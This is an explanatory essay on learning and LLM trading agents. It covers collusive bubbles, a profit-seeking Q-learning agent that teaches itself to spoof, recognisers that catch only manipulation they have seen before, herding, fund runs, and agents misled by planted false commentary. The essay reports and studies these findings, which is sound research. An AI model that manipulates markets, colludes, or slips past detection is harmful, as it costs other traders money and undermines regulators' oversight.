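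Bubbles are harder to coordinate than the restrained trading in the earlier study because each agent's profit also depends on when the others sell. One of the two obstacles Dou identifies is time inconsistency, which means that a plan that suited every agent at the start stops suiting them once a large bubble has formed. Suppose two agents have each bought half of the 200 shares at an average price of $105, and the price will collapse as soon as one of them sells. The first to sell gets $110 a share and makes $500, while the other gets $104 a share and loses $100. Each therefore has a reason to sell early, and an agent that expects the other to do so has no reason to buy at $107.

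The other obstacle is that an agent that stops cooperating with the others is hard to punish when no large bubble forms, presumably because it has little extra profit to lose. A threat that works during a bubble may therefore fail in the quieter periods when agents decide whether to start one.

The programs got past both obstacles without communicating. They learned what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, a more elaborate form of the price-trigger strategies that sustained collusion. Goldstein says the reactive programs did not produce the same trading pattern, which suggests that planning was essential and not just a way to learn faster.

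How far these results carry over to real markets depends a good deal on the trend followers. In the simulations they follow a formula, so they buy into the hundredth bubble as readily as the first. People who lose $6 a share might stop, or might try to sell before the agents do. But new trend followers can replace those who quit, and some trend followers are programs with fixed rules. The results also depend on how much capital the arbitrageurs have. If they had more, they could sell so heavily on day 2 that the price never got far above $104.

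### Drifting into spoofing

Researchers have used learning agents to study spoofing for more than a decade. *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015) modelled a spoofing trader as a reinforcement learner, partly to learn when manipulation is the best strategy and how regulators could make it less attractive. The researchers set out to model a manipulator, and their market had fixed rules and did not adapt to the agent.

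In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) studied what a trading agent would do if nobody intended it to manipulate prices. He used a simulated stock market in which many kinds of program trade through an order book. He first added a trader programmed to spoof, and used its activity to train a model to recognise sequences of orders that look like spoofing. He then replaced this trader with a simple Q-learning agent whose only goal was profit. The agent learned to spoof on its own, because spoofing was the most profitable strategy in that market.

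Telling the agent to maximise profit, without specifying how, was enough for it to learn to manipulate prices. It didn't need a concept of deception. The agent could place and cancel orders, and other programs changed their prices in response to the orders in the book. Sequences in which the agent placed an order, cancelled it and traded on the other side earned more than sequences in which it simply traded, so their estimated values rose.

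Byrd then tried to stop the agent from spoofing by using the recogniser to adjust its rewards. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a spoofing sequence earns 12 and an honest one earns 8, and the recogniser scores their resemblance to spoofing at 0.9 and 0.1. If the agent loses 10 times the score, its rewards become 12 − 9 = 3 and 8 − 1 = 7, and it learns to prefer honest trading. Byrd's retrained agent avoided spoofing and remained profitable, although it earned less than it could have by spoofing.

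That is encouraging, but the firm has to accept the lower profit, and the penalty applies only to behaviour the recogniser has learned to identify. Byrd expects the method to work for any unwanted behaviour that a recogniser can be trained to identify. But a recogniser would have no examples of a new kind of manipulation to train on, and Dou, Goldstein and Ji's coordinated bubbles might be hard to recognise from one agent's orders, since each agent only buys and later sells.

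A more capable learner does not necessarily spoof more. *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* (Warlick, 2024) summarizes a student project, supervised by Byrd, that replaced the Q-table with a neural network that could take in prices without sorting them into a few broad categories. After 45 simulated days of training, the network could also learn to spoof profitably, but it often learned to make money without spoofing. Warlick suggests this may be because it was better at inferring hidden features of the market, such as the market maker's habits. Agents may therefore spoof partly because they cannot find a better strategy. Greater capability is not a reliable safeguard, however, since the same network learned to spoof in other runs.

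Whether an agent learns to manipulate prices also depends on the goals its firm gives it. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas derive conditions under which a market-making program will learn to spoof. A market maker accumulates inventory, meaning shares it has bought and not yet sold, or has sold and must buy back. Spoofing can help the program return to its preferred inventory and can make it more likely to complete a round trip, buying at its lower price and selling at its higher one.

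In their model, a program spoofs more often the more inventory risk its owner tolerates. A likely explanation is that another trader might fill the spoof order before the program cancels it, and a tolerant owner minds less being left with the unwanted shares. This apparently outweighs the fact that such an owner also has less need to get rid of unwanted shares. A setting that appears to control only risk can therefore affect whether the program manipulates the market.

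### Harm to traders who learn from the order book

Spoofing harms traders because they use information that is normally useful. Wang and Wellman studied this in simulated markets with two kinds of ordinary trader. Zero-intelligence traders ignored the order book and relied on their own rough estimates of fundamental value. Belief-learning traders, which are closely related to the GD program from the first mixed markets, also used recent orders to estimate which prices others would accept.

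A spoofer can mislead a GD trader, such as the buyer in the earlier example that values a unit at 100. Suppose the spoofer posts large bids at 85 and nobody accepts them. The buyer treats this as evidence that sellers are refusing 85, so it estimates that lower bids have an even smaller chance.

| Bid | Estimated chance without spoofing | Expected profit | Estimated chance with spoofing | Expected profit |
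|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20% | 6 | 5% | 1.5 |
| 80 | 50% | 10 | 20% | 4 |
| 90 | 80% | 8 | 80% | 8 |

The buyer raises its bid from 80 to 90, although sellers are as willing to accept 80 as before. If the spoofer already owns units, it can sell them at the higher price. A zero-intelligence trader would not have changed its bid.

In Wang and Wellman's markets, belief-learning traders, which learn from the order book, did well when no spoofer was present and helped prices reflect fundamental value. Spoofing moved prices in the intended direction and generally reduced traders' total gains. When the researchers then let the ordinary traders reconsider their strategies, fewer chose to learn from the order book. In most of the markets some still did, because the information was useful even with a spoofer present, so those markets could still be manipulated.

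Spoofing makes belief-learning traders pay too much or sell too cheaply, and it leads some of them to stop learning from the order book, which had made prices more accurate for everybody. Traders can limit the damage without ignoring the book altogether. Wellman's group tested versions of the learning strategy that disregard orders at the price levels where spoof orders are most likely, or that correct their own bids for the expected bias.

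The spoofer in these simulations followed a strategy written by the researchers, whereas Byrd's agent learned its own. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a learned spoofer would harm belief-learning traders, but the traders in both were programs. A person watching the order book may be more suspicious than a GD program, or may react more strongly to a large order.

### A manipulator among people

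The most direct evidence from experiments with people comes from two studies by Veiga and Vorsatz, which Bao and colleagues review. Both used a program that bought and then sold, much like a pump-and-dump scheme, but the program followed a fixed script and did not learn.

In the 2009 experiment, 12 people traded an asset that was equally likely to have a high or a low payoff. Four of them knew which it would be. Everyone knew that a program was taking part, but not its strategy. The program waited 25 seconds, then bought 10 of the 24 shares in the market by repeatedly bidding slightly more than the best bid. It then sold them by undercutting the best offer, and finished 50 seconds before the market closed.

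The program distorted prices when the asset's payoff was low, but apparently not when it was high. One explanation is that uninformed traders mistook its purchases for those of people who knew the payoff was high. Suppose the asset is equally likely to pay $10 or nothing, and that without a manipulator its price rises sharply in 80% of markets where it pays $10 and in 20% of markets where it is worthless. A trader who sees a sharp rise can put the chance of $10 at 80% and value the asset at $8. If a program causes a sharp rise in every market, the rise carries no information, and the asset is worth $5 to someone who knows nothing else. People who are unaware of the program's strategy may still value it at $8, which is too much only if the asset turns out to be worthless.

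The rules of the experiment may have contributed, because nobody could sell borrowed shares. The four people who knew that the payoff was low could push the price down only until they had sold the shares they held. Bao and colleagues raise this possibility, and also ask whether prices would have recovered if people had known the program's strategy. The program also bought more than 40% of all the shares, far more than a single trader buys in most real markets.

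The manipulating program usually lost money, unsurprisingly, since it outbid everyone when buying and undercut everyone when selling. A firm that wanted profit would have stopped using it. But it still made prices less accurate, so a manipulator can harm other people even when it doesn't make a profit.

The 2010 experiment gave the asset three possible values and varied what people knew. In one version, half of the participants could rule out one wrong value and half could rule out the other, so together they had enough information to identify the right one. In another, six people had partial information and six had none. In the last version, a third of the participants knew the exact value and the rest knew nothing. Manipulation had a lasting effect on prices only in this last version, and again only when the value was low. Perhaps a misleading price rise is most convincing when other traders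 might know the asset's value. This time the program made money on average.

Leal and Hanaki tested what happens when people merely expect spoofing. Warning people about it changed their first forecasts but apparently not prices. A vague warning may have little effect because it does not tell people which orders to distrust. The experiment was not designed to measure how much people lose to an actual spoofer, and no experiment in Bao and colleagues' review measures this.

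No study in that review has tested a learned manipulator against people who have time to learn its pattern. Bao and colleagues ask how a program designed for profit would carry out a pump-and-dump scheme, and whether people familiar with it could bring prices back to fundamental value. In other, somewhat encouraging experiments, people became better at competing with fast trading programs within an hour, and many who faced a pricing program with a known strategy found a way to exploit it. A person who recognised the bubble in the four-day example could buy on day 1 and sell on day 3, taking part of the agents' profit and making the scheme less attractive.

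However, a manipulator that keeps learning could change its pattern as people learn to recognize it, and a bubble is easier to spot in hindsight than on day 2. Early theoretical work mentioned in Goldstein's slides suggests that people may keep an advantage over algorithms in many cases. But if that advantage comes from private information, it will not help most of the people a manipulator profits from, because they have none and rely on the price instead.

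## Can learning agents destabilise financial markets?

Learning agents can destabilise a market even when none of them tries to manipulate it. The main danger is that many similar agents respond to the same signal by all selling or all buying at once. In some simulations, agents rushed to withdraw their money from a sound fund or drove prices to many times fundamental value. In others, they traded more sensibly than finance professionals. None of these studies put people and learning agents in the same market. The best-documented crisis involving both people and algorithms, a crash in 2010, centred on a program that did not learn.

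### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In the 2010 Flash Crash, US share indices had already fallen more than 4% that day when they dropped another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. These figures come from the official report by staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares, whose summary appears in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The fall briefly wiped out about $1 trillion of market value, according to CNNMoney (2010).

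At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. E-Minis are futures that follow an index of large US companies. Extracts from the report on TraderPlanet show that the company used an algorithm that aimed to make up 9% of trading volume. The company could instead have arranged a single block sale or had a person manage the trade. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the algorithm based its orders on the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time, and sold everything within 20 minutes.

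The rule was based on the assumption that high volume meant the market could absorb more selling. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast traders buy those contracts and quickly resell them to one another, volume might rise to 20,000. The algorithm then sells 1,800, even though no new buyers want to own them. In the actual episode, high-frequency traders and others absorbed the selling at first, and the algorithm sold more as volume rose.

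The trouble then spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier, some at a penny or less. An invented order book shows how this can happen. Programs bid for 1,000 shares at $99.90. Below them, people bid for 100 shares at $99 and 100 at $95, and a forgotten bid for 100 shares waits at one cent. Someone who sells 300 shares at whatever price is available gets $99.90 for each. If the programs cancel their bids first, the same seller gets an average of $64.67 per share, and the last 100 shares sell for a penny each.

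People contributed to the crash too. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* there was no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day, and sellers were struggling to find buyers before the big sale began. People at the fund company also chose the algorithm and its settings.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Kirilenko and colleagues and describes the 2010 flash crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules acting in unison. The official account only partly supports this, because it begins with one very large seller in a market already short of buyers. The crash is stronger evidence of a feedback loop, in which a program reacts to conditions it is helping to create.

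The crash is only a partial guide to how learning agents would behave. A program that had learned to avoid selling cheaply might have slowed down as the price fell. But a program trained in calm markets might have learned that high volume makes large sales safe, and made the same mistake without anyone writing the rule. Investigators could read the 9% rule and see why the algorithm kept selling, but a neural network's decisions would be much harder to explain. Learning agents can also change their behaviour after a shock, perhaps all in the same direction.

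### Independent and correlated sellers

A single agent's adjustments can cause instability, as with chaotic autobidding, but a market can usually absorb one small trader's mistakes. Absorbing them is harder when many traders make the same mistake.

Suppose that 100 funds each own a company's shares, that each fund's agent sells on one day in ten, and that each sale lowers the price by 10 cents. Selling then lowers the price by $1 a day on average. If the agents decide independently, then on 97% of days between 4 and 16 of them sell, and on about one day in 40 million, 30 or more do. If all 100 follow the same signal, then on nine days out of ten nobody sells, and on the other day they all sell and the price falls by $10. Testing a single agent would not reveal which case applies.

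Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. Ross and colleagues use a standard formula for this. If σ² is the variance of one agent's behaviour, ρ is the average correlation between two agents and N is the number of agents, then

Variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Adding agents shrinks the first part towards zero but leaves the second part unchanged. The table applies the formula to the selling example and shows how much the share of agents that sell typically varies from day to day (its standard deviation).

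| Correlation between agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points |
| 0.2 | 13.7 percentage points | 13.4 percentage points |
| 1 | 30 percentage points | 30 percentage points |

Even a modest correlation between traders removes most of the benefit of having many of them. It therefore matters how alike learning agents are, and studies differ a good deal on this.

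### Do language models herd?

Agents that all sell on the same bad news are not herding, because none of them is going against its own information.

The Federal Reserve study *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Traders take turns to buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and a private signal of the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. An automated market maker adjusts the price after each trade.

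In one version, the market maker knows the traders have information, so it adjusts the price fully after every trade. In the other, the traders know there is news, but the market maker believes there is only a 15% chance of any, so it adjusts the price slowly. The table shows what the asset is worth to the next trader after two purchases, assuming informed buyers followed their signals.

| Price adjustment | Price | Value after a good signal | Value after a bad signal | Best choice after a bad signal |
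|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 84.5 | 92.7 | 70.0 | Sell |
| Slow | 57.9 | 92.3 | 68.6 | Buy, which is herding |

Herding is never profitable when the price adjusts fully, because the price already reflects the information from earlier trades. If the price adjusts slowly, the asset is still cheap enough after two purchases that even a trader with a bad signal can expect to profit from buying it.

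The professionals followed their own signals in 46% of decisions with full adjustment and 51% with slow adjustment, while four language models averaged 61% and 97%. The professionals traded in the same direction whatever their signal in 19% of decisions with full adjustment and 12% with slow adjustment, compared with 9% and none for the models. These last figures somewhat exaggerate the difference in herding because they include trades against the crowd, which the professionals made more often than trades with it under full adjustment.

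The models avoided herding partly by mistake. They often ignored the earlier trades and valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. At a price of 84.5, a model that reasons this way sells against the crowd whatever its signal. At 57.9, it follows its signal and misses a chance to profit from herding. Consistent with this, the models never herded when adjustment was slow, even though herding was the best choice in more than a third of those cases.

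Telling the models to act like a profit-maximising professional barely changed how they traded. Hansen and Lee then told them when theory made herding the best choice. With slow adjustment, the models now herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15. No firm could give its agents such exact advice in a real market, but training them on profits might push them the same way.

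Another test showed how agents can make the same mistake without copying one another. The signals were normally white for good news and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, a quarter of all decisions were to buy on bad news or sell on good news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made this error every time, although its instructions explained the colours. The more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet was largely unaffected. If many firms had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a market with such a signal, their agents would all have traded the wrong way.

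In the experiment, people and models traded in separate groups, so the results cannot show whether people would herd less or start to follow the models if they traded together.

### Runs on a fund

Investors can also cause a crisis by withdrawing money from a fund at the same time. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, simulated a fund with 50 investors. Of these, 30 choose between redeeming their share for 1 now and waiting for a later payment. The other 20 always wait. The fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay those who leave, using up 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out. If W investors redeem, each investor who waits gets

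2 × θ × (50 − 1.25 × W) ÷ (50 − W)

Here θ measures how strong the fund's investments are, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Strength of investments (θ) | Payment for waiting if nobody redeems | Payment for waiting if the 29 others redeem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.05 |

Redeeming is always better below 0.5, and waiting is better above about 0.77 even if all the other investors redeem. In between, each investor does best by doing what the others do, so a run can happen just because investors expect one.

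When the formula set a guaranteed payment, Q-learning investors handled both extremes correctly. In the middle range, they all redeemed if θ was below about 0.56 and all waited if it was higher. The researchers then made θ the chance that the fund would pay at all, and investors who waited got nothing if it defaulted. The average payment stayed the same, so in theory the investors' behaviour should not have changed. But they now all redeemed even in some cases when waiting was better whatever the others did, and they generally began to wait only when θ reached about 0.85.

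The cause resembles the over-pruning that Dou and colleagues found among trading programs. Suppose θ is 0.8 and a program correctly estimates that waiting pays 1.60. With a learning rate of 0.1, each default cuts the estimate by a tenth, so five in a row lower it to 0.94, below the certain payment of 1. The chance of five defaults in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but such a run is likely to occur at some point in 500,000 rounds of training. Everyone who waited loses money in a default, so their estimates fall together. Once some redeem, waiting pays less for the rest. As exploration fades, the programs have fewer chances to discover that waiting still pays.

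Over-pruning raised the trading programs' profits, but here the same kind of error hurts the programs that make it. The researchers call it the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a hot stove and then avoided cold ones too. Reducing the loss in a default weakened the effect. When investors got 0.75 back instead of nothing, with the average payment unchanged, they began to wait at a point about 0.2 lower and no longer ran when waiting was clearly better. A lower learning rate delayed the run but did not remove its cause.

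Continued exploration would also help, but Anand and colleagues consider it unrealistic because training is costly. This argument is less convincing for a firm that trains its program in a simulator, where a bad experiment wastes only computing time. Their result is a good reason to check how a trading program handles rare losses, but it doesn't show that every program that learns by trial and error would cause a run.

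LLM investors, all using DeepSeek's R1 model, hardly reacted to the default risk, because they calculated the average payment instead of learning from bad luck. Their weakness was in the middle range, where some redeemed and others waited, even though they all had the same prompt and the model's randomness was set to the minimum. Some expected everyone to wait for the higher payment, while others expected a run or prepared for the worst, which shows that agents built on the same model do not always act alike.

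When the LLM investors instead each had their own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, they all worked out a cut-off and redeemed if their estimate was below it. In one round with θ at 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 waited because their estimates differed. Differences in information can therefore prevent a full run even when every agent uses the same method.

The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the work for a wider audience, concludes that the design of AI agents is itself a source of instability. The simulations support this for runs among agents. But the study compares the agents with economic theory rather than with human investors, who also start runs on sound funds. It therefore cannot show whether replacing people with either type of agent would make runs more common.

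### Bubbles among language models

Two papers from April 2026 studied whether LLM agents create bubbles. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a 2008 experiment by Hommes and colleagues in which six participants forecast an asset's price over 50 periods. Their forecasts determine the price:

Price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) ÷ 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the fundamental value. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.10, so a shared forecast far above fundamental value nearly comes true. Participants earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price, and they earn nothing if they are off by more than 7.

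People formed bubbles in five of the six original markets. Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times the fundamental value of 60, for at least three periods. They tested 15 language models, each in markets made up only of its own copies. Four models formed a bubble in every run, one did so in 40% of runs, and ten never did. Three of those ten always forecast 60 or very close to it.

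The weakest models tended to make cautious forecasts that could not sustain a bubble, and some of the strongest worked out the fundamental value. Models in between could project an accelerating rise but did not anchor their forecasts to fundamental value, so greater capability did not always mean fewer bubbles. When the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-14B, one of the models that formed bubbles, its bubbles disappeared.

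Mixing models made the outcome hard to predict. One market combined six models, only two of which had formed bubbles in markets made up only of their own copies. Bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, sometimes after 25 fairly calm periods. The models that had priced the asset correctly in those single-model markets must have contributed to the bubbles, because the price could not have risen so far if they had kept forecasting the correct price of 60.

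One experiment placed a stronger model among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Flash started by forecasting 60, then switched to predicting what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 536 per period, compared with 388 for each of the others, and bubbles formed and burst faster than in markets of Qwen3-14B alone. GPT-5 Mini also switched, but more cautiously. It earned less than its rivals, and bubbles formed more slowly.

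These agents could not bet against a bubble. They earned money only for accurate forecasts, so forecasting 60 while the price was 400 would have earned nothing. A real trader who thinks a share is worth $60 can sell it at $400, which pushes the price down. The experiment shows that a capable agent may follow a bubble when doing so is profitable, but it leaves out this kind of selling, one of the main forces that could stop the bubble.

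Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested 14 models as trading agents. Each market had 20 or 24 agents trading shares with a constant fundamental value of 14. Agents could sell only shares they owned, and all trades in a round took place at one price. Prices typically missed fundamental value by about 11 with Llama 3.1 70B and by about 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. Two versions of Google's Gemini differed almost as much. An upgrade from one supplier could therefore change how a whole group of agents behaves, for better or worse.

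Across the models, agents expected recent price rises to continue and traded heavily on that belief. In surveys of human investors, the link between what they expect and what they buy is much weaker. Ouyang and Sui suggest that inertia and the effort of trading hold people back, while a language model has its own forecast in view when it writes an order. If so, people's slowness to trade may calm a market slightly, and delegating to an agent would remove that effect.

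The researchers also changed the prompts of every agent in a market. Bubbles grew when the prompts encouraged agents to chase rising prices and shrank when the prompts directed them to fundamental value. Directing agents to fundamental value is a useful safeguard if a firm knows that value, but firms rarely do. The results also imply that a badly worded prompt in a popular trading product could push thousands of agents to trade in the same direction.

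Neither experiment included people alongside the models. Saxena and colleagues compared their results with the earlier human markets, and Ouyang and Sui note that markets with both people and models could behave quite differently.

### Acting alike on true and false information

Stronger models may also trade more like one another. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 market situations, which differed in price trend, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between price and fundamental value. They excluded the part of each model's trading that responded to this gap, because such trades push the price towards fundamental value, and compared the rest.

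Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability had more similar leftover trades. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so using agents from several suppliers might not protect a market much. Averaging across models would remove at most about half of the variance of a single model's leftover trades, however many models were included.

The link with ability is less certain than 21 pairs of models would suggest, because each of the seven models appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Weak models also give more erratic answers, which lowers their correlation with every other model. Strong models may be more alike partly because they interpret the same trends and analysts' views more consistently. That could still destabilise a market, but only if the shared interpretation is wrong.

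The researchers next simulated a market in which the fundamental value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They replaced noise traders with copies of one language model, a few at a time. When the models received reasonably accurate information about fundamental value, every increase in their share of the market brought prices closer to that value. Agents that act alike can therefore make a market work better. The least capable of the three models did best, because it traded most heavily on any apparent gap between price and value.

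The result reversed when the researchers had every agent read eight false comments each round claiming that the displayed fundamental value was 25% to 30% too high. Suppose the true value has just risen to 120 while the price is still 100. An agent that trusts the display buys, but one that takes 25% off values the asset at 90 and sells, which pushes the price further from the true value.

In markets made up entirely of misled agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Only 42% of orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, pushed the price towards fundamental value, compared with all of its orders when it read ordinary, mixed commentary.

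The false comments told agents to trade on the lower value, so this was closer to a deliberate attack than to a misleading news story. A firm could give its agent other sources to check such comments against. Each market contained copies of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mix of models would have resisted better. The markets also included no people, who might have doubted the comments or believed them too. The experiment gives strong evidence that shared false information is dangerous, but weaker evidence that it is more dangerous when agents are more capable.

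### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the agents make a profit. Hansen and Lee's agents profit from being right about an asset's final value, and other traders matter only as a source of information, whereas Saxena and colleagues' agents profit from predicting one another. Gemini 3 Flash could calculate the fundamental value, but this helped it only while the other agents used that value too. A model that looks stable in the first task may therefore join a bubble in the second.

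An agent's architecture matters most when bad outcomes are rare and large. In the only direct comparison, by Anand and colleagues, default risk misled the program that learned from its own results but not the one that reasoned from a description, but that description was accurate. The false commentary in Ross and colleagues' market shows how badly a reasoning agent can do when its description is wrong. A Q-learning program that could not read would have ignored the commentary.

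Rewording a prompt can change how LLM investors behave. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and investors from a prompt but kept the payments unchanged, fewer LLM investors chose the equivalent of redeeming. The researchers suspect that financial language makes the models more cautious. Testing an agent with one prompt therefore gives a firm limited evidence about how the agent would behave with another.

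Whether the agents share their information may matter more than whether they share a model. Hansen and Lee gave each agent a separate signal, so a wrong signal misled only one agent. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same commentary, so their errors could not cancel out. Real trading agents probably have some private data but read much of the same news. None of the models in these studies is among the most capable now available, so the results for particular models will become outdated sooner than these differences in design.

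### What people do when liquidity disappears

People can calm a market by buying when programs stop, but they often withdraw too. Hansen and Lee point to 2008, when banks stopped lending to one another and even sound institutions lost access to funds. In the 2010 flash crash, buyers were already scarce before the large sale began. Some people or programs must have bought, since prices recovered within minutes, but the accounts of that afternoon do not show how many of those buyers were people.

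In the earlier experiments with older programs, people sometimes coped better than the programs during crashes, but they seemed able to steady erratic programs only when they could keep up with them. Circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move, would give people more time to decide.

The simulations of newer agents can't settle whether learning agents can destabilise markets, because most leave out the loss of liquidity that made the 2010 flash crash so severe. Ross and colleagues' market maker keeps its spread at 0.5% however far the price moves. Hansen and Lee's market maker always trades at the posted price. Anand and colleagues' fund pays the same discount on its assets whether one investor leaves or thirty do. Saxena and colleagues' market has no orders to cancel. Ouyang and Sui's agents can stop bidding, but they have no borrowed money to repay, so none is forced to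 sell when buyers disappear.

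## How can these agents be tested before they deal with people?

A firm can test a trading or bidding agent in several ways before releasing it, but most of these tests don't involve people. Replaying past prices shows whether a strategy would have lost money if the market had not reacted to its trades. Simulators, games between agents and audits of past prices show more about how an agent affects others. Only a trial with people can measure what people gain or lose.

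### Why replaying past prices fails

Most professional investors test a strategy by market replay, also called backtesting. A computer runs through historical data and calculates what the strategy would have earned, but the recorded market does not react to the strategy's trades. Suppose a share dipped from $100 to $99 and then recovered. An agent that buys 1,000 shares at the bottom and sells them at the top makes $1,000 in the replay. In a live market, its own buying might raise its average purchase price to $99.60 and its selling might lower its average sale price to $99.50, for a loss of $100.

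Replay is even worse at revealing harm to others, because the recorded traders cannot react to the agent. A spoof order cannot mislead them, trend followers do not chase a price the agent has pushed up, and rivals cannot learn to hold back from competing. An agent that would manipulate prices or collude in a live market can therefore pass the test.

Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, measured the difference using ABIDES, an open-source stock exchange simulator that can run both kinds of test. For the replay, they fed it an hour of real orders and added a purchase twice the size of the best offer. The price jumped, then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the recorded orders kept arriving unchanged.

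The interactive test replaced the recording with 100 zero-intelligence traders and added an order that bought everything on offer within 1% of the best price. Each simulation ran twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without it, so any difference came from the order. This time the price settled at a new level. The simulated traders held different numbers of shares after the order, which changed what they would pay for more shares, and some adjusted to the new quotes.

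Balch and colleagues do not claim that the interactive version is more realistic. Nobody can observe how a real market would have moved without a particular order, so there is no direct way to check. However, a lasting effect fits existing models of price impact better.

### What simulators assume about people

The traders in this ABIDES experiment decide at random whether to buy or sell. Each has a rough estimate of fundamental value and asks for a certain profit, but will sometimes accept less to trade immediately. They don't panic, follow trends or infer anything from a large order waiting in the order book. A spoofing agent could look harmless among them because they are hard to fool. ABIDES can simulate other kinds of trader, but someone has to write their rules.

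A newer approach is to train simulated traders on market data. In *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents*, Zhang and Yu trained ten neural networks, each on a different stretch of prices for a fund that tracks the NASDAQ-100 share index. Another network combined the ten networks' trades into a price change. Zhang and Yu then trained a trading agent in this simulated market and tested it on 12 periods not used in its training. Its largest fall from a peak averaged 5% across those periods, compared with 9% for buying and holding the fund.

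Price data do not show who traded or why, so the ten networks imitate an imaginary trader instead of real ones. This trader buys before large rises and sells before large falls, and Zhang and Yu identified those rises and falls by looking ahead in the data. One of the ten learned never to trade, and all ten finished an unseen test period within 0.01% of their starting wealth. The market has one asset and no order book, so it cannot represent spoofing or vanishing liquidity. The final test was also a replay, so it does not show whether the simulated market reacts as a real one would.

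### Playing against unfamiliar opponents

Another weakness of many simulations is that agents meet only copies of themselves or partners they trained with. Game-based evaluation instead asks which agents firms would choose to use, given what their rivals might use. Suppose a firm can choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, with these profits:

| The firm's program | Profit if the rival's program is collusive | Profit if the rival's program is competitive |
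|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 10 | 5 |
| Competitive | 8 | 6 |

If both firms use the collusive program, each earns a profit of 10. A firm that switched to the competitive program would earn only 8, so neither gains by switching. Collusion is therefore an equilibrium, as is competition. If the competitive program instead earned 11 against the collusive one, firms would abandon the collusive program. A test that paired the collusive program only with a copy of itself couldn't distinguish these two cases, because the profit would be 10 in both.

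In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) built much larger tables of this kind for programs that set product prices. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning sellers until their strategies settled, then sorted the 1,000 programs by how well each did with its training partner and against an opponent designed to exploit it. Some had learned to compete, some colluded but were easy to exploit, and some colluded robustly.

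Each type of program could then adapt at different speeds. Luo and colleagues paired programs at random, excluding pairs that had trained together, and had them play 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. They repeated this with many pairings and starting prices, and looked for combinations of type and speed in which neither seller would gain by switching to another.

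Collusion survived in some of these equilibria. When the sellers had equal costs, one equilibrium paired collusive programs that adapted quickly, and their profits were about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. Another equilibrium, with a mixture of programs, reached about 50%. Programs that had trained together could exceed 80%, so testing programs only against their training partners would have overstated the danger.

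When firms could choose their programs and one seller's costs were 20% lower, that seller did best with a competitive program and collusion broke down. Calvano and colleagues had earlier reported an index of about 76% even when one seller's costs were twice the other's. They reached a different conclusion because they gave the programs the same settings instead of letting firms choose.

Luo and colleagues also tested LLM agents based on GPT-5-mini, in games of 50 rounds with four possible prices. An agent with no record of earlier games usually set the competitive price. Two versions with records of earlier games against cooperative opponents came close to full collusion, and one of them could restore high prices after a long spell of competition. A firm that tests a fresh copy of its agent could therefore miss behaviour that appears once the agent has months of trading records to read.

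The results depend on which strategies the tester enters. Luo and colleagues entered no strategies based on human behaviour, but a tester could add one that undercuts rivals, as many people did against pricing programs in the laboratory. A program that colludes with other software might be a poor choice when some of its rivals undercut it this way.

### Making an agent break ranks

In Tran and Yu's forced-deviation test, the tester makes one agent cheat in a copy of a running market to see whether punishment makes the cheating unprofitable. The test provides strong evidence because the tester causes the cheating instead of waiting for it, but the result depends on the details.

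One of them is how long the tester watches. In the earlier example, Finn gains $2.25 by defecting from his cartel with Gita, and each day of competition afterwards costs him $2. He ends up $0.25 ahead if Gita competes for one day, but $1.75 behind if she competes for two. A tester who stopped watching after one day would wrongly conclude that nothing deterred Finn from defecting.

The tester should also try deviations of several sizes. In Dou and colleagues' quiet market, a tiny disturbance had no effect, while one ten times larger set off full punishment. A rival may cut its price to increase its immediate profit rather than to punish the deviation, so the tester should compare its response with that of a seller that ignores the future. LLM agents' answers vary from run to run, so each comparison involving them needs many repetitions.

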